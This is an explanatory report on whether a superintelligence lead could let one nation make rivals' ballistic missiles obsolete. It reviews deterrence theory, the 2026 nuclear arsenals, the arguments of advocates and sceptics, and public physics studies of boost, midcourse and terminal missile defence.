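# Could Advanced AI Let One Nation Make Its Rivals' Ballistic Missiles Obsolete for a Time?

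## What would it mean to make ballistic missiles obsolete?

A ballistic missile is a rocket that fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc to its target. Those with a range above 5,500 kilometres are called intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The United States, Russia and China threaten one another with nuclear weapons carried by ICBMs and by similar missiles on submarines. For more than 65 years, engineers in the United States have looked for ways to shoot such missiles down. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), nobody has yet shown that any system works against a realistic ICBM attack.

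Some writers on artificial intelligence think superintelligence could change this. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) follows the AI company OpenAI in defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Many of these writers also expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within weeks or months, leaving other states little time to react. On this view, the first state to own a superintelligence could, for a while, defend itself so well that its rivals' nuclear threats would lose their force.

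### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making the consequences look too severe or success too unlikely. Nuclear deterrence has mostly relied on fear of the consequences, since a state that launches a nuclear attack expects one in return. That expectation holds for a surprise attack only if the victim has second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Whether weapons would survive the attack matters more than how many a state has. Five thousand warheads in one known depot would provide no second strike, while a single submarine that nobody can find might be enough. So Russia and China move some of their missiles around on trucks, the United States spreads its weapons over silos, submarines and bombers, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

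As long as both sides can retaliate, a first strike is suicidal, and there is a limit to how hard either side can push the other. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained this on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over what Moscow cares about most, because Moscow can always raise the risk of nuclear war. But nuclear weapons don't deter everything. Goldstein and Salib point out that America's arsenal did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, since no American president could credibly threaten a nuclear war over it. Nuclear weapons protect a state's own territory and the survival of its government. A shield good enough to remove that state's threat of retaliation would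 put both at risk.

Lalwani lists three ways to take away a rival's second strike. A state could destroy the weapons before launch, in a counterforce first strike. It could disable the rival's nuclear command and control, which is the sensors, people and communications leaders use to decide on and order a nuclear strike. Or it could intercept the missiles in flight. An attacker can combine these methods, and much of the argument about AI and missile defence depends on the combination. A first strike that misses a few weapons leaves the rival able to retaliate only weakly and without coordination, and a modest missile defence might intercept much of that retaliation.

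Theorists and policymakers have long disagreed about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Most academic theorists hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that stopping the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a rival's nuclear weapons could do without hoping to eliminate it. Its supporters see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Winter-Levy seems right that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question that no measurement of interceptors will settle.

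Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. An imperfect missile defence can still upset that stability. Suppose a defence would fail against a full attack but could cope with the weaker retaliation a rival could mount after being struck first. Its owner would then do better by striking first than by waiting. The rival, knowing this, would be tempted to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands.

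### Thirty minutes of flight

A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. The American Physical Society estimates that the 11,000-kilometre flight from North Korea to Boston would take about 40 minutes. It divides an ICBM's path into three phases.

The boost phase, when a missile's engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes for most current ICBMs. This is an attractive time for a defender to intercept the missile, because its large, hot rocket and bright plume are easy to see and all its warheads are still on board. But the interceptor has to be close enough to reach the missile within those few minutes. Solid-fuel missiles leave even less time. North Korea's Hwasong-18, for example, probably burns for only about 170 seconds.

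The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. For 20 to 30 minutes the warheads coast through space alongside the spent rocket stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys the attacker has released. This phase gives the defender the most time, but it is also where discrimination, or telling real warheads from decoys and debris, is hardest, because with no air to slow them, a light decoy and a heavy warhead travel alike.

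The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 kilometres. Air resistance strips away the lighter objects, but less than a minute remains, so only an interceptor very near the place under attack can reach the warhead in time.

Submarine-launched ballistic missiles go through the same three phases, but a submarine can fire from an unexpected direction or from closer in, and an attacker must find it under the sea before destroying it. A shield that stopped every ICBM but no submarine-launched missile would leave a large part of each rival's ballistic force intact, so any claim that ballistic missiles are obsolete has to cover both. Bombers are slower, taking hours to reach their targets, and their crews can turn back. They carry bombs or cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that fly under power inside the atmosphere the whole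 way. An interceptor that works only in space cannot hit a cruise missile.

### The arsenals in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the most recent full count and estimates each state's holdings as of January 2026.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads (military stockpile) | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
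| Warheads deployed on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 |
| of which on ballistic missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 | 34 |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China's ICBM figure leaves out 300 launchers for an intermediate-range missile. Even so, China has more ICBM launchers than Russia or the United States, but it stores most of its warheads away from the missiles, and many silos have no warhead assigned to them. Kristensen and Korda assign 150 warheads to the 320 silo launchers of one type. Their figure of 34 deployed warheads is a guess, which they consider quite uncertain, at what a few units and submarines may carry in peacetime. China's force is growing faster than any other. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says that even 1,000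 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

All of these numbers could rise. Russia has about 2,020 warheads for its ballistic missiles but carries fewer because it wanted to stay within New START, the treaty that limited Russian and American deployments. The United States has about 2,700 and loads each of its ICBMs with a single warhead, although half of them can take three. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. A shield sized for today's deployed warheads could therefore prove too small even if a rival built no new missiles.

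### Three meanings of "obsolete"

The most ambitious meaning is a shield that stops a full attack. Leakage, *q*, is the share of incoming warheads that get through a defence. If *N* warheads arrive, *qN* get through on average. If each interception succeeds or fails independently of the rest, the chance that none gets through is (1 − *q*)^*N*, which falls exponentially as *N* grows.

In a more modest sense, a rival's missiles would be obsolete if a shield could stop the reduced retaliation that follows a first strike. Suppose an attacker destroyed every Russian nuclear weapon except those on one submarine. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia's submarines carry about 704 warheads and that roughly 11 of the 13 boats are armed at any time, which works out to about 64 warheads per armed boat. The table compares the two tasks.

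| Warheads to stop | Share intercepted | Average number getting through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,596 (all on Russia's ballistic missiles) | 90% | 160 | practically nil |
| 1,596 | 99% | 16 | practically nil |
| 1,596 | 99.9% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 64 (one surviving submarine) | 90% | 6.4 | 0.1% |
| 64 | 99% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% |

The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a large American city could kill a million people and flatten 100 square miles. A defence that stopped 99 of every 100 warheads, far better than any that exists, would still let sixteen through in a full attack. It would have about an even chance of stopping every warhead from a single submarine. A leader probably couldn't count on even these odds, because a decoy that fools one interceptor is likely to fool the next, so failures would tend to happen together.

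The second task is easier for the shield only because the attacker has already found and destroyed nearly all of the rival's force at once. To do that, the attacker must be willing to start a nuclear war. This kind of shield makes a first strike less dangerous to the state that launches it, but it doesn't make missiles obsolete in the sense most readers would expect.

The least demanding meaning is that the rival's leaders doubt their missiles would get through. Much of the official case for missile defence relies on creating this doubt. The American government's 2022 review of missile defence listed, among its aims, complicating an adversary's decisions by adding doubt about whether an attack would succeed. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* makes a similar case for Golden Dome, the programme begun in January 2025 for a layered missile defence of the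 whole United States. It argues that an adversary has two reasons to hold back if he expects his attack to fall short and also expects a devastating reply.

A partial defence may well be enough to make a rival doubt that its missiles would get through, and no particular interception rate is necessary. Such doubt could plausibly deter small attacks, because a leader thinking of firing two or three missiles to frighten Washington would have to worry that all of them would fail. But to ignore a rival's nuclear threats, a state's own leaders must be confident that the missiles will not arrive, and the rival's uncertainty does not give them that confidence. A state also cannot control what its rival believes. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does cost estimates for Congress,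 called the strategic consequences of the $1.2 trillion defence unclear because they depend on how an adversary perceives the system and responds.

Golden Dome shows how easily these meanings can be confused. President Trump's order of January 2025 calls for defence against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which sounds like a shield against a full attack. But a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the system that the CBO priced at $1.2 trillion, and the office cautioned that to "fully engage" an attack is not to "fully defeat" it (DefenseScoop, 2026). The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, has set a narrower goal for the first stage, due by 2028. It is meant to deter a limited strike by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* and the Arms Control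 Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) both describe this first mission.

### Missiles, deterrents and time

Even a perfect defense against ballistic missiles would not by itself eliminate a nuclear deterrent. It would matter a great deal, since ballistic missiles carry nearly nine-tenths of Russia's deployed strategic warheads and nothing else delivers so many so quickly. But Russia also has about 586 warheads for its bombers, roughly 200 of them at bomber bases, and a state with time to prepare has other means of delivery, from cruise missiles to smuggled bombs. Goldstein and Salib describe a threat that requires no delivery. A cornered state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping that the prospect of damage to the world's climate would deter everyone. It is unclear whether other states would believe such a threat.

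How long any advantage would last also matters. A window is the period between the day one side can use its advantage and the day the rival cancels it. Its length depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts, two speeds that Winter-Levy compares in the 80,000 Hours interview. Fast takeoff increases the first speed, but not necessarily by as much as the phrase suggests, because someone still has to build, test and deploy the defence before it gives any usable advantage.

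The second speed depends partly on money, and the usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker adds. At a ratio of three, a rival who buys another billion dollars' worth of missiles and decoys forces the defender to spend three billion. Guetlein has acknowledged that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work over the long term. A state with fifteen times its rival's economy could still sustain a bad ratio for years. The United States has roughly that advantage over Russia, but not over China.

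## Who expects superintelligence to give its first owner this edge, and why?

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is still the fullest statement of the claim. He argues that the leading state could overcome the cost problem if robots built and ran the factories, making thousands of interceptors for each missile its rival owns. Russia has 532 launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles, so even a thousand interceptors for each launcher would mean more than half a million. Aschenbrenner writes of "millions of missile interceptors".

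### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War of 1991 to show what even a 20- or 30-year technological lead can do. An American-led coalition with guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft beat Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

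Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the Gulf War can't show that a technological lead defeats a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner argues for that separately. He expects better sensors to find truck-mounted missiles and even the quietest submarines, and stealthy drones the size of mice to sabotage weapons before launch. He also expects the same advances in sensing and targeting to improve missile defence, and cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. This is weak support, because Iran's weapons carried conventional explosives over a fraction of an ICBM's range, and many were slow drones. Letting 1% through, which Israel could tolerate, would also be intolerable in a full nuclear attack.

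Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of only months might be enough, but he does not predict a missile shield within months of superintelligence. For a state with that short a lead, he lists superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and engineered diseases, none of which requires half a million interceptors. The robot factories belong to a slower scenario, in which automated labour raises economic growth to tens of per cent a year and the leader outproduces everyone else within a decade.

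He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down. He also mentions "impenetrable missile defense" in the same sentence as new weapons a thousand times more destructive than today's. He expects new defences to upset deterrence "rapidly and repeatedly", and if he is right about that, a later invention could make the missile defence obsolete.

### Later versions of the claim

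In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can overpower its rivals, but their nuclear deterrents stay intact. A "strategic monopoly" also cancels those deterrents, leaving rivals at the state's mercy. They say one invention that might bring a strategic monopoly is a "defensive superweapon", an anti-ballistic missile system that removes a rival's ability to strike back.

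They give this system one sentence and don't explain how it would tell warheads from decoys or how anyone would build it. These omissions matter less because their main thesis is that rivals would sabotage an AI project before it produced such weapons, which requires only that rivals fear a shield.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, argues that missiles have historically improved slowly enough for the other side to protect its ability to retaliate. If the United States had instead had finished ICBMs in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been sorely tempted to strike first. The essay predicts that superintelligence will produce a jump of that size. It concludes that nuclear arsenals protect a state only for a time, which the state must use to build its own AI and strengthen its second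 strike.

But the same author doubts that a shield would be enough on its own, because it would cost too much, take years to build, and miss bombs that arrive by some other route. The author finds it plausible only as a way to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. The answer also depends on the rival. For China it is "probably not", because China has its own AI industry and could respond. Russia can hardly compete in AI, but the author expects it to decline through economic exhaustion, as the Soviet Union did, without anyone having to intercept its missiles. The small nuclear powers have fewer warheads to stop, so a shield would be most useful against them.

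Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks that by the mid-2030s, automated engineering could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop (*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, 2026). He too assumes the shield would be used alongside a first strike. The two most careful advocates therefore expect a shield to stop only a retaliation already weakened by that strike.

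### Laboratory heads and officials

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, able to work without supervision and produce anything from videos to weapons systems. He says this depends on the present exponential trend continuing, which he calls uncertain. His prediction concerns the capacity to do research, and it leaves open whether even a country of geniuses could design a working missile shield.

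*AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), gives a more detailed military example. In it, by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that a decade brings a century's progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first went to sea, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that boat's service life. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not predict when, or whether, it will happen.

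U.S. officials mostly talk about winning the AI race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece hostile to Trump, quotes the president telling a reporter in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins". It also cites David Sacks, who coordinated the administration's AI plan, for the view that the United States must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order of November 2025 compares the task to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In these statements, officials predict that AI will bring military power but don't explain how it would neutralize a nuclear arsenal.

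Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, came closer to the question on the podcast behind ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. They discussed whether AI could make the oceans transparent and how that would affect missile submarines. Vaddi recalled that people in nuclear policy used to ask why they needed to discuss AI when they had so many other problems.

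### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in order. Assembled from their various statements, it goes like this:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI over its nuclear-armed rivals.
2. The lead speeds up weapons research by decades.
3. The research becomes hardware that the state has built, tested and deployed.
4. The hardware stops nearly all the warheads a rival can still launch.
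5. All this happens before the rival adapts.
6. The leading state can use the result, because its leaders trust the shield enough to ignore the rival's threats.

The conclusion depends on all six premises being true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%. At 90% each, the probability is about 53%. The assumption about earlier premises matters because a five-year lead makes every later premise more likely than a five-month lead does.

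Aschenbrenner argues that AI that automates AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. But he also thinks China could build data centres and power plants faster than the United States, and could steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories tighten their security. Hendrycks and colleagues, and Pimpale, consider only what a state with a lead could do. Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching superintelligence a week early would mean little if the rival's AI stayed nearly as good.

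The claim that AI would speed up weapons research attracts the least opposition, though the evidence for it is thin. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, with the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by keeping flawed theories in use. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but say there are few measurements.

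The political scientist James Fearon objects to the way people argue about what such research might produce. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything physics allows, he says, the only sensible policy is to destroy every AI project everywhere. He would rather ask what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict an attack route that a general picks by tossing a coin in private.

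The step from research to deployed hardware is less certain. Fearon points out that a brilliant design still needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Then the armed forces have to learn to use it. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. Aschenbrenner assumes that robots will remove most of this delay, while Pimpale argues that cheap engineering would remove much of it even without robots. The historical examples favour the doubters, but humans did the adopting in all of them. The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the delay would remain once machines did most of the work.

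Fearon considers a near-perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. An attacker could add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles and orbiting weapons that change course unpredictably, and nobody could test the defence at full scale. He says that tracking enough of these weapons would "almost surely" become computationally impossible. That is a strong claim, given that the work he relies on most, by Edward Geist of RAND, mainly concerns a disarming first strike. He also concludes that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, though most of his chapter argues only that it is unlikely to.

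Goldstein and Salib "remain unsure" whether AGI could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. They point out that nuclear weapons are an old, simple technology and are not networked, and that seawater limits how far usable sound from a submarine's engines can travel. But they allow that AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Their reasons for doubt mostly concern whether an arsenal would survive until launch. A warhead's simplicity doesn't protect it from an interceptor once it is in flight, so their doubts count most against versions of the argument that need a first strike.

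Delaney, who collects arguments from both sides without endorsing them all, suggests that if a country tried to disable an arsenal with tiny drones, dozens of warheads could remain usable. One Russian submarine carries roughly that many, and even a 99% effective shield could not be relied on to stop them all.

Many of the doubters expect the rival to adapt in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who spoke to 80,000 Hours about their *Foreign Affairs* article "The end of mutual assured destruction?", think deterrence will probably hold. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to give more people the authority to launch, or to build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. The Modern War Institute article says AI helps those who hide weapons as well as those who look for them. For example, underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine. The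 article says any decisive lead in this contest would be "fleeting and hard to assess". Pimpale disagrees because he thinks a state without comparable AI could not build its countermeasures quickly or cheaply enough.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, says the first country with these capabilities could have unprecedented coercive power. Fearon offers North Korea as a counterexample, since the United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy but has not been able to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Hendrycks and colleagues say much about whether leaders would dare to rely on a shield. Fearon doubts that many leaders would think a first strike worth the risk, because no one could reliably estimate its chance of success.

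*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* largely agrees in a reply to a reader, saying that a democratic government that cares about its cities would need near certainty before acting, while a regime less troubled by losses might act on a smaller lead. Delaney similarly distinguishes an advantage big enough to win from one big enough to win with almost no losses. A state with only the first kind might still decide against risking a few of its cities.

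| Premise | Who argues for it | Who mostly assumes it | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large AI lead | Situational Awareness | Hendrycks and colleagues, Pimpale | *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, for a lead over China |
| Faster weapons research | Situational Awareness, Pimpale | Hendrycks and colleagues | Kapoor and Narayanan, for science in general |
| Deployed hardware | Pimpale | Situational Awareness, Hendrycks and colleagues | Fearon, Modern War Institute |
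| Nearly all warheads stopped | Situational Awareness; Pimpale, after a first strike | Hendrycks and colleagues, as a possibility | Fearon; *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, for a shield alone |
| Rival adapts too late | Pimpale | Situational Awareness | Fearon, Goldstein and Salib, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Modern War Institute |
| A usable result | Pimpale | Situational Awareness, Hendrycks and colleagues | Fearon |

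A rival might act on this argument even if it is wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, right or wrong. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He doesn't go higher partly because China's leaders may find such predictions hard to take seriously. The Modern War Institute article suggests that American officials tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons, because such talk could worsen a nuclear competition with Russia and China that the United States may no longer be able to afford to dominate.

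## Why can no state stop a large missile attack today?

To make a rival's missiles obsolete, the owner of the first superintelligence would have to stop nearly every warhead the rival could still launch. The United States has spent more than $400 billion (in 2020 dollars) on missile defence since 1957 and still can't count on stopping a handful of missiles from North Korea. Russia and China have missile defence programmes too, but the American Physical Society considers them of little strategic relevance to the United States for now.

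In the Society's 2025 study, a panel asked whether the United States could stop a relatively easy attack, either one North Korean ICBM or ten launched less than a minute apart, each with a single warhead that cannot manoeuvre. The panel judged American defences weak against even this attack and expected them to stay weak for 15 years. It did not analyse Russian and Chinese forces, which it expected to be much harder to stop. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the panel's conclusion when the study's first edition came out, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

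### Boost phase: most interceptors are in the wrong place

North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. The American Physical Society estimates that a defender would need about 45 seconds to detect the launch and another 20 to work out the missile's path. An interceptor fired at that point would have about 220 seconds to reach the missile, because after 285 seconds the warhead is moving fast enough to hit an American city. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 would leave the interceptor only about 120 seconds.

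An interceptor launched from land, a ship or an aircraft can't get far in that time, so it typically has to start within about 500 kilometres of the point of impact. Ships in a narrow strip of sea off North Korea or Russia might be able to intercept a Hwasong-15 bound for the East Coast if they fired without taking time to decide, but they couldn't intercept a Hwasong-18 on the same course. Russia and China are big enough to launch from deep inland, where a ship's interceptors couldn't reach a missile in time.

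Interceptors in orbit pass over every country but can't stay above any of them. A satellite low enough to attack a missile while its engines are burning circles the Earth about every hour and a half. An interceptor could reach a Hwasong-15 from about 1,000 kilometres away, and a circle of that radius covers less than 1% of the Earth's surface. So at the moment of a launch, nearly all the interceptors are out of range. Engineers call the ratio of interceptors in orbit to interceptors in range the absentee ratio. The table shows how many interceptors the Society thinks the United States would need.

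| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit, firing almost automatically | Interceptors in orbit, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are minimums. They hold only if every interceptor works and North Korea uses no countermeasures, and even then Alaska and the northern cities of the mainland would be undefended.

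The Hwasong-18 burns for a little over half as long as the Hwasong-15 but requires four times as many interceptors. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, set out the geometry behind this. An interceptor's reach is roughly

*r* = *v* × (*t*_hit − *t*_fire),

where *v* is its speed, *t*_fire is the time at which it sets off and *t*_hit is the latest time at which a hit is useful. The area within reach grows with the square of *r*, so halving the reach quadruples the number of interceptors needed. In the American Physical Society's model, an interceptor takes about 40 seconds to accelerate to 4 kilometres per second, which costs it about as much distance as 20 seconds at full speed. That leaves the equivalent of 200 seconds against the Hwasong-15 and 100 against the Hwasong-18. Half the time means half the reach and a quarter of the area.

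The number of interceptors needed also rises in proportion to the number of missiles, since each interceptor can hit only one. At the same rate, a hundred missiles like the Hwasong-18, all fired from one area, would require 160,000 interceptors. An attack launched from all over Russia or China would require fewer, because launches from a wider area bring more of the constellation within range. But the attacker chooses where to launch, so the defender has to plan for an attack from the most crowded missile field.

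The defender could try to improve either term in the formula by using faster interceptors or firing them sooner. Stein and colleagues think 4 kilometres per second is the most feasible speed, though they also model 6 and 8. Faster interceptors need much bigger rockets. The physicist David Wright has suggested that one capable of 9.9 kilometres per second would weigh nearly 20 tons, while the Society assumes its slower one would weigh about 400 kilograms. Stein and colleagues also consider firing only 15 seconds after launch, but that would leave almost no time for a human to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

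The attacker can also shorten the time available to intercept its missiles. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that a state willing to carry less payload could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. That year Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who supported orbiting interceptors, assumed that the defender would have 600 seconds to stop the Soviet SS-18. Stein and colleagues put the SS-18's burn time at 245 to 264 seconds. The 600 seconds included the time the missile takes to release its ten warheads one after another, so an interceptor arriving at second 595 would have stopped only the last of them.

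Even a hit may stop the engine without destroying the warhead, which would then fall short of its target and could still explode. A warhead fired from North Korea at the United States might come down in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States. The Society's panel did not try to solve this problem but noted that the warhead would probably land somewhere thinly populated.

### Midcourse phase: which object is the warhead?

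Once the engines stop, the defender has more time but no longer knows which object to hit. A warhead is only about a metre long, and the attacker can release balloons of aluminium-coated plastic that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors. It can also put the real warhead inside a balloon, so that knowing what a bare warhead looks like doesn't help the defender, or give every object a different shape, coating and temperature, so that the warhead doesn't stand out. Breaking up the last rocket stage adds debris that looks like warheads on radar.

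Today's midcourse interceptors carry a kill vehicle, a small guided craft that destroys its target by colliding with it. The American system's kill vehicle first detects the cloud of objects about a minute before impact, when each object is only a point of light. It can't resolve their shapes until the last few seconds. Ground radars track the cloud for longer, but current kill vehicles have only a limited ability to receive and use their data.

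An attacker could also blind the radars. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a region of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it. In a 1963 Pentagon study of one type of radar, much smaller and thinner clouds of this kind caused tracking errors averaging 4 kilometres, far too large for hitting an object a metre long. Higher-frequency radars might still track objects for part of their flight, but they would also be less able to pick out the warhead.

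How well decoys would work is somewhat uncertain. No public source describes what North Korea has built. An attacker might need flight tests, which others could observe, to trust a decoy made to look like a warhead, but could probably do indoor tests of a balloon that hides a warhead. American intelligence concluded in 1999 that Russia and China had been working on countermeasures for decades and would probably sell them. It would be rash to build a national defence on the assumption that their decoys don't work.

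### The American ground-based system

The United States has deployed only one system to defend its mainland against ICBMs, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, each costing about $70 million. Its operators would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead, so the whole force could engage about ten objects, including decoys.

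In 20 tests since 1999, the interceptors destroyed their targets 11 times, or 55%. With so few tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, even if all the tests were independent trials of the same design. The rate is more uncertain still because the interceptors carry three types of kill vehicle with different records.

The tests were also easier than a war would be. The American Physical Society lists several things they left out:

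- Only two tests used targets that flew as far as an ICBM.
- As of 2021, no test had included realistic decoys. When testers did use decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and told the interceptor's computer about the difference beforehand.
- In every successful test, the testers picked a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background.
- Nobody has tested the system against several missiles at once, and it has fired more than one interceptor at a target only once, when it fired two.

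The Pentagon's testing office is more favourable, saying the system has shown that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures, provided all its sensors are available. The Society's panel partly agrees, accepting that the system may have some capability against one missile or a few. They disagree mainly about North Korea, and neither claims that 44 interceptors could stop a large attack.

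A new interceptor is due in 2028. The Pentagon plans to buy 21 for deployment and 10 for testing, at a lifetime cost of $18 billion, or more than half a billion dollars each. Each will carry several kill vehicles, so it can attack several objects, but this doesn't help it identify the warhead. In 2020, the Navy also destroyed one ICBM-range target with a ship-based interceptor, but the conditions were highly favourable and the ship still had to move to a better position first.

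### Terminal phase: defending one place at a time

Air resistance strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before a warhead explodes. An interceptor that waits for this can protect a city or a military base, but defending a whole country would require a great many interceptor sites.

The U.S. Army designed its Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD) to protect areas about the size of a military base from shorter-range missiles. To try to intercept an ICBM warhead, it would need a much faster interceptor with twice the range, among other upgrades, and nobody has tested it against one. THAAD can fire at targets just above the atmosphere, where light decoys could also fool it until the last minute of flight.

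An attacker who knows which cities have interceptors can aim at the others, or send more warheads at one city than its interceptors can stop. So the defender has to buy protection for every place worth attacking, even though the attacker needs to overwhelm only a few.

### Israel and the Gulf

People often cite successful missile defences in the Middle East as evidence that a national shield could work. The Atlantic Council credits them with saving hundreds, if not thousands, of lives in Israel and the Gulf countries and on American ships during the recent war there. Its estimate may well be right, since a defence against conventional missiles can be very useful without being close to perfect.

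Israel's Iron Dome intercepts simple rockets that fly up to about 70 kilometres at roughly 1 kilometre per second and carry about 10 kilograms of explosive. According to its defenders, it stops 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages. Because it does not engage every rocket, that is only 40% to 45% of those launched at the area it defends.

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is a better test because it included about 120 ballistic missiles. The 99% interception rate that Aschenbrenner cites also counts drones and cruise missiles, but an American Physical Society panel looked at the ballistic missiles separately. About half failed at launch or in flight. Of the remaining 60 or so, roughly ten hit their targets, and perhaps another ten landed too far away to be counted. The panel concluded that Israel and the United States intercepted 60% to 80% of the ballistic missiles that didn't fail. Iran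 had also given advance warning, so five countries had time to prepare.

The record in the Gulf is mixed. In 1991, American Patriot batteries hit few, if any, of the Iraqi missiles fired at Israel and at American forces. In November 2017, a Patriot battery in Riyadh fired five interceptors at one missile launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, but the warhead flew past them and exploded at the airport.

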